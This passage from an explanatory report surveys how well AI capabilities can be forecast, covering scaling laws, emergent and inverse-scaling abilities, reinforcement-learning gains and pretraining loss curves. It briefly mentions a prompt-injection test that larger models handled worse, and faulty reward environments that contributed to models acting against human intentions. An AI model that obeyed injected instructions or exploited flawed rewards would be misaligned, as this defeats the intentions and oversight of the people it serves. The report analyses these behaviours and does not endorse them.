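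Small changes in set-up also altered the trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's data but improved cleanly in another group's experiments, which used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues say that forecasting is unreliable under current practice but that better techniques may fix this.

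The 39% depends on judging plots by eye. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, points out that Lourie and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a close fit. Robertson had OpenAI's o3 model classify the same 46 plots. It classified three tasks as predictable under a very strict prompt and 23 under a prompt closer to the study's own definition. Another prompt, run twice, gave 24 and then 30. The spread shows that 39% is a loose estimate, though an AI model reading charts isn't an authoritative judge either. None of the runs classified any of the 13 trendless or worsening tasks as predictable, so the finding that prediction fails on a substantial minority of tasks still holds.

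Lourie and colleagues note that the software behind Gadre's results contained wrong answers for Social IQa, one of the noisy tasks. They say they left it out of their analysis, but it appears in Robertson's list of the 46 tasks.

The 39% found by Lourie and colleagues is compatible with Apple's much better results because the two studies tested different things. At Apple, Krajewski and colleagues tested 12 popular benchmarks with a single training recipe, extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, and fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues included every task in a collection, many of which were too hard for the models tested.

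This explanation can be checked against Gadre's 17 tasks, because a very small model had to beat guessing by at least 10 points on each. Comparing the two lists shows that Lourie and colleagues classed 11 of those 17 tasks (65%) as predictable, but only 7 of the other 29 (24%). Beating guessing makes a smooth trend much more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain scale, which differs by task, and only for a fixed mixture of training data. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on code and maths stayed at the level of guessing. A company is in a similar position to theirs when it forecasts an established benchmark for a slightly larger version of its current model. If the benchmark is new and all the company's small models fail it, the 39% figure is more relevant.

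### Two newer methods

#### Hints for models that score zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give weak models enough help to get off the floor. For example, they show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score almost nothing without it. The researchers fit one formula to compute and help together, then use it to forecast a larger model's score with no help.

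In one test on GSM8K, a stronger model that had seen the solutions gave the weak model hints by influencing each token the weak model wrote. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard sigmoid's prediction was 13 points too low.

Across several model families and three benchmarks, the simpler hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The largest error came from a standard sigmoid that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It predicted almost 100% for the family's largest model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

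These comparisons somewhat favour hints, because the main results cover only families in which some models scored zero and others didn't, and standard fits struggle most with those families. They are also hindcasts, meaning they predict results that already existed. The GSM8K forecasts depended on training several copies of most models from different random starting points. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

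#### A neural network as forecaster

Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked with other colleagues on a possible remedy, a small neural network trained on 144 public training runs to predict how a model's scores will develop. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use the same kind of sigmoid as the two-step method.

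But the network is given the first 20% of a training run and predicts the other 80%, so it extrapolates at most fivefold within a single run and can't forecast a model's scores before training starts. The comparison with logistic laws is also hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues gave those laws the true later loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but not the run's early scores, which the network had. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that uses those scores.

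The rest came from using the loss on individual tokens, which an average hides. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also relies on more detailed loss data and needs over 200 validation sets to convert loss into benchmark scores accurately.

The network also gives error ranges. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were slightly too narrow. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such ranges as a weakness of their work.

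### What has been predictable so far

Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks that are easy for today's leading models, and from models that hadn't gone through post-training. In May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* noted that nobody had tested earlier scaling-law methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. The hint experiments have since covered competition maths and expert-level exam questions, but only on open models.

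In the table, the compute gap is roughly how many times more compute the target model used than the runs the forecast was based on. Errors are in percentage points unless marked as relative.

| Task type | Study | Compute gap | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 17 tasks | Gadre and colleagues | 20 | 0.05–2.9% (relative) |
| Average of BIG-Bench Hard | Owen | 10 | 6 |
| Single tasks in Gadre's data | Gadre and colleagues | 20 | 2–82% (relative) |
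| Single BIG-Bench tasks | Owen | 10 | 18 |
| Multiple choice, eight benchmarks | Bhagia and colleagues | 80–200 | 0.3–11 |
| Multiple choice, ARC-Challenge only | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10,000 | Slight underestimate |
| Twelve benchmarks, including maths and code | Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 | 0.5–5.6 |
| Programming, without the hardest problems | OpenAI | At least 1,000 | No figure; one of six groups clearly missed |
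| School maths, small models near zero | van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 | 3 with hints, 13 without |
| Rest of a training run, 66 tasks | Hu and colleagues | Up to 5 | 2.0 |
| Agent tasks, from other benchmark scores | Ruan and colleagues | Not applicable | Close, on three scores |

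## Abilities that jumped, stalled or worsened with scale

Benchmark forecasts are weakest on tasks where small models score no better than guessing. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which larger models succeeded at such tasks. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so by their definition nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending the smaller models' scores.

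Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers is a typical example. The smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right, but the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about $10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold in one model family was a poor predictor of the threshold in another.

GPT-3's developers misjudged what would improve scores on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Scores stayed flat as GPT-3 grew, and the largest model did no better than guessing. The developers suspected the model's design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

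### Are the jumps real?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each step of an answer right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. If a test gives credit only when all $n$ steps are right, the expected score is

$$\text{Score} = p^{\,n}$$

For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

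| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 98% | 67% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the score, and raising it from 90% to 98% adds another 55. A small test can hide the early progress, because a model with 80% per-step accuracy has a 31% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether such jumps depend on the metric. When they scored four- or five-digit answers as entirely right or wrong, performance jumped with model size. When they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, it improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of 39 metrics, exact match and multiple choice. That figure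 is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Better evidence comes from image models, where they produced jumps by choosing a harsh metric, although they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in those models.

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at many points during training. They recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This may be because the exams ask for a letter, so a model that can't yet connect letters with answers would show no improvement on any metric.

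The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four tasks on which even partial-credit scores jump, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. Harsh scoring probably explains many of the early examples of jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all.

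### Whether a smoother metric helps

A program that is 90% correct usually doesn't run. For a user who needs the whole answer, the jump from 12% to 67% is real, regardless of how accuracy on the individual steps changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

The smoother metric is still useful to a forecaster, because it shows progress in models whose whole answers are nearly all wrong. One can forecast the accuracy per step and then raise it to the power $n$. Taking logarithms gives the same calculation in another form:

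$$-\log(\text{Score}) = n \times (-\log p)$$

The loss per step is $-\log p$. If this loss falls as a power law in compute, the negative logarithm of the score does too. This helps explain why OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate, and why the direct law tested at Apple could fit whole benchmarks.

Converting per-step accuracy $p$ into the share of fully correct $n$-step answers, $p^n$, has two weaknesses. First, it magnifies errors. Over 20 steps, a forecast of 96% accuracy per step when the truth is 98% gives 44% fully correct answers instead of 67%. Second, it assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit is untrue. For a model with 90% accuracy per step, the formula predicts 12% fully correct answers. The actual share would be zero if the model made exactly two mistakes in every answer, and 90% if all its mistakes fell in a tenth of the answers.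 A forecaster can check the formula by comparing $p^n$ with the actual score of a model that sometimes succeeds, but that requires having such a model.

### Why multiple choice is hard to forecast

Multiple-choice questions have only one step, but accuracy on them is hard to predict for a different reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the wrong options. A model's loss on the right answer depends only on the probability it gives that answer, while its accuracy also depends on whether it gives any wrong option a higher probability.

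Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one of them, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

A larger model can even have a better loss and a worse result. In this invented example, the probabilities add up to less than one because the model can also continue with text that isn't among the options:

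| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Loss on right option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 2.30 | Correct |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.35, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.20 | Wrong |

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to all the answer options. Converting that share to accuracy reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

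Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem, because shifts between wrong options don't cancel out. A shift matters only if it moves a wrong option above or below the right answer. The Brier score doesn't help much, since it also depends on the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, so the curve for a whole benchmark can be smooth even when scores on single questions track compute poorly.

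This matters for the two-step forecasts described earlier, because their "task loss" covers only the correct answers. Fitting a sigmoid to that loss relies on the wrong options continuing to behave as they did in the small models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that these probabilities usually rise with the probability of the right answer, but can differ by several orders of magnitude when the right answer's probability is the same, so it's unclear whether such forecasts would work.

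### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models perform worse than smaller ones. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no higher prizes, largely because the entries didn't demonstrate serious real-world consequences. The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on each.

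One of them, Hindsight Neglect, shows a model ten bets and says whether taking each was the right decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The final question describes a bet that won but was still a bad one to take, because it had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. Small models guess, while larger ones pick up the false pattern that winning means the decision was right, and above about $10^{22}$ operations many score below chance. GPT-4 did well, although extending that curve would have led a forecaster to expect it to do very badly. OpenAI used this reversal as its example of a capability that is hard to predict.

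McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of larger models' worse performance on some tasks: the models follow misleading examples in the prompt, repeat memorised text when told to change it, imitate faults in their training text, or solve an easier task that resembles the real one. For instance, when asked to round a number to two significant figures, some larger models consistently rounded it to two decimal places.

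Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had used about five times as much training compute as the largest model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they report that scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four and improved throughout on one. They speculate that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models learn the distracting one, and large models learn to ignore it. Even where scores recovered, the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four declining curves flat or U-shaped, so the direction of a trend can depend on how the prompt is written.

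Performance can also improve with scale at first and then worsen, as it did on McKenzie and colleagues' Prompt Injection task, which tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later instructions. A safety team that had tested only small models would have wrongly expected larger ones to do better.

Newer models have largely overcome the original tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and most scored almost perfectly on one of those tasks, Hindsight Neglect. But on other tasks designed for the study, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger open models also did worse than smaller ones on some ordinary questions, which made up 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since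 a search through enough questions will turn up a few.

### Past gains and the next gain

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gain on a task from one increase in model size was a poor predictor of the gain from the next. It used published results from Google and DeepMind to compare each task's gain from a small to a medium-sized model with its gain from the medium-sized to a large one. The correlation was about zero for DeepMind's Gopher, on both BIG-Bench and MMLU. For PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

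Commenters objected that many tasks have only about 100 questions, so the scores are noisy. The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the medium-sized model raises the first gain and lowers the second. The two effects can be written as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{first gain}, \text{second gain}) = \tau^2 - \sigma^2$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between tasks in how fast they truly improve, assuming each keeps its own pace, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one score. A correlation of zero therefore requires the two to be about equal. The author thought it unlikely that they would cancel out every time.

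Several commenters offered another explanation, that performance on each task follows an S-shaped curve and the curves rise at different model sizes. A task on which models still score at the level of guessing has no past gain but may be about to improve, while one that has just improved may have little room left. Past and future gains can then be uncorrelated even if every curve is smooth. The analysis is good evidence against predicting a task's next gain from its latest gain between a single pair of models. It is much weaker evidence against methods that use many models, such as the observational scaling laws described earlier, which did far better.

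### Uneven progress in 2026

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's recent GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness that had seemed to be fixed. This claim is based on a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

Models have barely improved at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on general tests of agents, scored near 50%, about what guessing would score. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and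 Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different prompts.

With so few pairs, luck moves a score by about five points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing and the ranking of the models means little. But a model that matched the researchers' 77% would have stood out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the best model used very little reasoning, so the test may understate how well the researchers and the model could do with more effort.

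In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had 20 models plan experiments on fixed research problems, which a separate AI agent then carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert with 2.3 times less computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Two other studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about which part of research is harder for AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI proposals match human research communities in broad direction but fall far behind in concrete approaches.

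The trend in TasteVal also depends on the metric. The leading models' ability has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by savings in computing power, compared with every 14 months before. It has doubled every 14.6 months when measured by final score, with no break in the trend. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute. Someone paying for experiments may care more about compute savings, while someone who wants the best possible result may prefer the final score.

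Some jumps are too large for a choice of metric to explain easily. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026, according to R&D World. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. The launch scores gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate. But the models differed in many ways, so the jump doesn't show the effect of scale alone.

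### Did anyone predict which ability would appear when?

In an objection to OpenAI's loss chart that Mowshowitz reproduced, Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The research on emergence mostly supports him. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores were still close to random, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise. Du and colleagues identified their loss threshold from models that had already crossed it.

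Performance on long tasks is hard to predict from pretraining loss because small differences in accuracy per step compound. To have an even chance of getting every step right, a model needs 96.6% accuracy per step on a 20-step task and 99.7% on a 200-step task. Pretraining loss is an average, so it can't reveal a three-point difference on the particular steps that matter. Predictions for each level of loss would also have missed what OpenAI's models gained from post-training while their loss was flat.

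The objection is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't have placed abilities on the chart before OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, though OpenAI's own staff had the figures. Some abilities are also predictable once models begin to succeed occasionally, as with HumanEval. But nobody has shown a reliable way to predict the loss at which models will first manage something that all current models fail at. OpenAI's suggestion that a certain loss will bring transformative capabilities therefore has little support from past forecasts.

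The table sorts the main examples by the shape of their curves. GPT-3's arithmetic appears twice because the shape of its curve depends on the measure used. A flat curve may also be temporary. For example, Word in Context would have been in the "flat" row before PaLM.

| Shape | Capability | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth | Arithmetic, counting wrong digits | Steady improvement across GPT-3 models |
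| Smooth | HumanEval without the hardest problems | GPT-4 close to the forecast for most groups of problems |
| Smooth only on average | Large collections of benchmark tasks | Small errors for averages, often large ones for single tasks |
| Sudden | Arithmetic, whole answers only | Near zero, then a jump at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 |
| Sudden | Word in Context | Guessing for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, better with the largest PaLM |
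| Sudden | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% in March 2026, 62.7% by September on the standard set-up |
| Flat | Judging safety research proposals | Most models near chance, including two that led on general tests of agents |
| Reversed | Hindsight Neglect | Guessing, then below chance, then high scores |
| Reversed | Ignoring injected instructions | Improvement, then decline |

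## Gains that come after pretraining

Companies measure pretraining loss on the base model, the text predictor that pretraining produces. Even a perfect forecast of that loss therefore leaves out whatever reinforcement learning (RL) adds later.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's figures, as oaoage tabulated them, show an even wider gap between GPT-4o and o3 than between GPT-4o and o1:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
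| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes AECI as Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so its scores should not be compared with those on Epoch AI's website. The public scores are also imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as noisy, the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be due to chance, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could not. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best models gain 16.6 ECI points a year. If the two indices have similar units, the gap between GPT-4o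 and o3 represents about 16 months of progress, with almost no change in loss.

### What changes after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the successful ones. Reasoning models such as o1 learned this way to write a long chain of thought, in which they try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Each token of this reasoning takes inference compute, the computing power used to run the model.

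More inference compute can raise a score without any further training. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts would solve it at least once 65% of the time with 10 attempts and 90% of the time with 22. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. A chain of thought is more flexible than separate attempts because later steps can build on earlier ones, but it doesn't lower the loss either. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

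### Does reinforcement learning have scaling laws?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two plots of the model's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. The score rose steadily with RL training compute in one plot and with inference compute in the other. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), about 100 times more RL training raised the score from around 33% to 66%, and about 100 times more inference compute raised it from around 20% to 80%. These plots are probably the closest published support for Altman's statement that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run a model. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and each plot has only a few data points. The trends also can't continue for long. At 30 percentage points per tenfold increase,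 the inference trend would reach 100% before compute increased another fivefold.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large public study of the question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They fitted a sigmoid to the pass rate $R$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

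$C$ is RL compute, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the model approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula distinguishes changes to the recipe that raise the ceiling from those that only get the model there sooner. Longer answers and larger batches, for example, raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

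Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. For their main test, they fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely. This is a useful result, but it extrapolates by a factor of two, while OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. They also measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't predict performance on other kinds of work.

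A factor of two is too little to tell a curve that is about to flatten from one that isn't. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both fitted almost perfectly. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. An invented example shows why both can fit. With $R_0 = 30\%$, $A = 70\%$ and $B = 1$, the sigmoid and the line that touches it at its midpoint give these pass rates:

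| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Sigmoid | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| 100 | 69.6% | 96.1% |

The study's longest run was also small by industry standards, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or on the order of $10^{23}$ operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies don't disclose how much of their compute goes to RL, but their largest RL runs could easily be a hundred times the size of any in the study.

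### What these gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 plots and concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL training compute. Companies could make such large increases at first because they started from a very low base. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase in RL compute only doubles total training compute, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Ord therefore expects most further gains from RL to depend on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

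The 10,000 figure depends heavily on the estimated RL slope. Ord takes this to be half the inference slope, so a gain that requires 100 times as much inference compute requires 10,000 times as much RL compute. The approximate scores above give a figure closer to 4,000, and if a better method doubled the RL slope, it would be 100. Epoch AI points out that the recipe Khatri and colleagues developed had more than twice the slope of an older method, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. However, Ord found broadly consistent results when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5.

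Theory also suggests that RL needs a lot of compute, as Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. By comparison, a pretraining loss of 0.9 nats is about 1.3 bits per token, although some of that is noise that no model could learn.

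The evidence on running costs is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

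*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower decline in prices across 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, far short of the tenfold fall Altman described. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes Zhu's estimate of the yearly rate by two thirds. Both findings can be true if last year's ability gets cheaper while buyers move to newer models that use more tokens per task. That would support Ord on the cost of the newest abilities, but not on how long they stay expensive.

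The broader worry that progress would soon depend almost entirely on inference looks weaker now than when Ord wrote, because pretraining progress has sped up again. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

### Why mathematics and coding gain most

RL needs a way to score attempts, and some tasks are much easier to score than others. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Answering a question can mean searching hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer is quick. Checking every statement in an essay, by contrast, can take longer than writing the essay. A computer can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests, millions of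 times at little cost. Judging whether a research proposal is promising is hard to automate, and most models still perform close to chance at it.

Checkable answers also help when the model is in use, because it can discard its failed attempts. They make progress easier to measure too, which may be part of why mathematics and coding seem ahead of fields that lack good tests.

Progress differs even between mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI and 164 on the software part. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software, although its overall score is two points lower than Astra's. Neither a single loss figure nor the overall index could have predicted that difference.

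### Is loss still the underlying measure?

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large dataset. On this view, reinforcement learning brings out abilities that pretraining made possible, so pretraining loss shows how much ability there is to bring out. OpenAI has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

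Some experimental evidence suggests that better pretraining reduces the compute needed for RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a study by Khatri and colleagues in which a larger mixture-of-experts model used one sixth of the RL compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model, though the two models also differed in design. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had both a large drop in loss and a clear jump in capability.

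Kaplan agrees that loss is informative but, in a passage Faisal quotes, describes it as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He points out that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) also gives his reasons for the two worries mentioned earlier, that companies could game such a limit and would shift their effort to RL. A company could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the practice settings in which its models earn rewards, and has evidence, which Kaplan calls preliminary, that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents of models acting against human intentions.

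Larsen and colleagues illustrate how the loss could be gamed by imagining a capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text. A subtler version would be a model that gives a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Its average loss would rise by about 0.02, enough to cancel nearly a year of OpenAI's progress at the 2022–2025 rate.

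A company that uses its loss curve to impress investors has the opposite incentive, and it can lower the loss by training on more text like the test set. Ord raised this concern about OpenAI's chart, which measures loss on code, because newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results are reassuring because his findings for open models hardly changed when he switched between code and web text. His fit needed release date as well as loss, which suggests that Pachocki and Kaplan are each partly right.

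A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that capability is flat. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A falling curve is better evidence of improvement, but it can't show how large the improvement will be on a particular task.

### Questions to ask about a pretraining curve

- **How much did scores change between the company's past models with similar losses?** This gives a rough size for what the curve leaves out. For GPT-4o and o3 it was 22 points.
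- **What text does the company measure loss on, and has it added more of that kind of text to its training data?** If it has, ask for the loss on a different kind of text as well.
- **Which capability index does the company set beside the curve, and who calculated it?** Outsiders can't check an internal index.
- **How much inference compute did the model use for each score, and what did it cost?** Two models are easier to compare at the same cost per task.
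- **Does the forecast include gains from RL?** If so, ask how far beyond its longest run the company is extrapolating, and whether it tested the forecast on tasks unlike those in training.
- **How has the model improved on work that no program can check?** Gains in mathematics and coding are a poor guide to this.

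## Capability trends over time and the breaks in them

A chart of test scores against release dates reflects every source of improvement, from larger pretraining runs to longer reasoning, so it is a fuller record of progress than a loss curve. It is also the usual evidence for the claim that AI improves at a steady rate. The two best-known charts plot the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Each has looked like a straight line for a year or more at a time, but both became steeper in 2024. Since late 2025, Anthropic's internal index and OpenAI's pretraining loss have also begun to improve faster.

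### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

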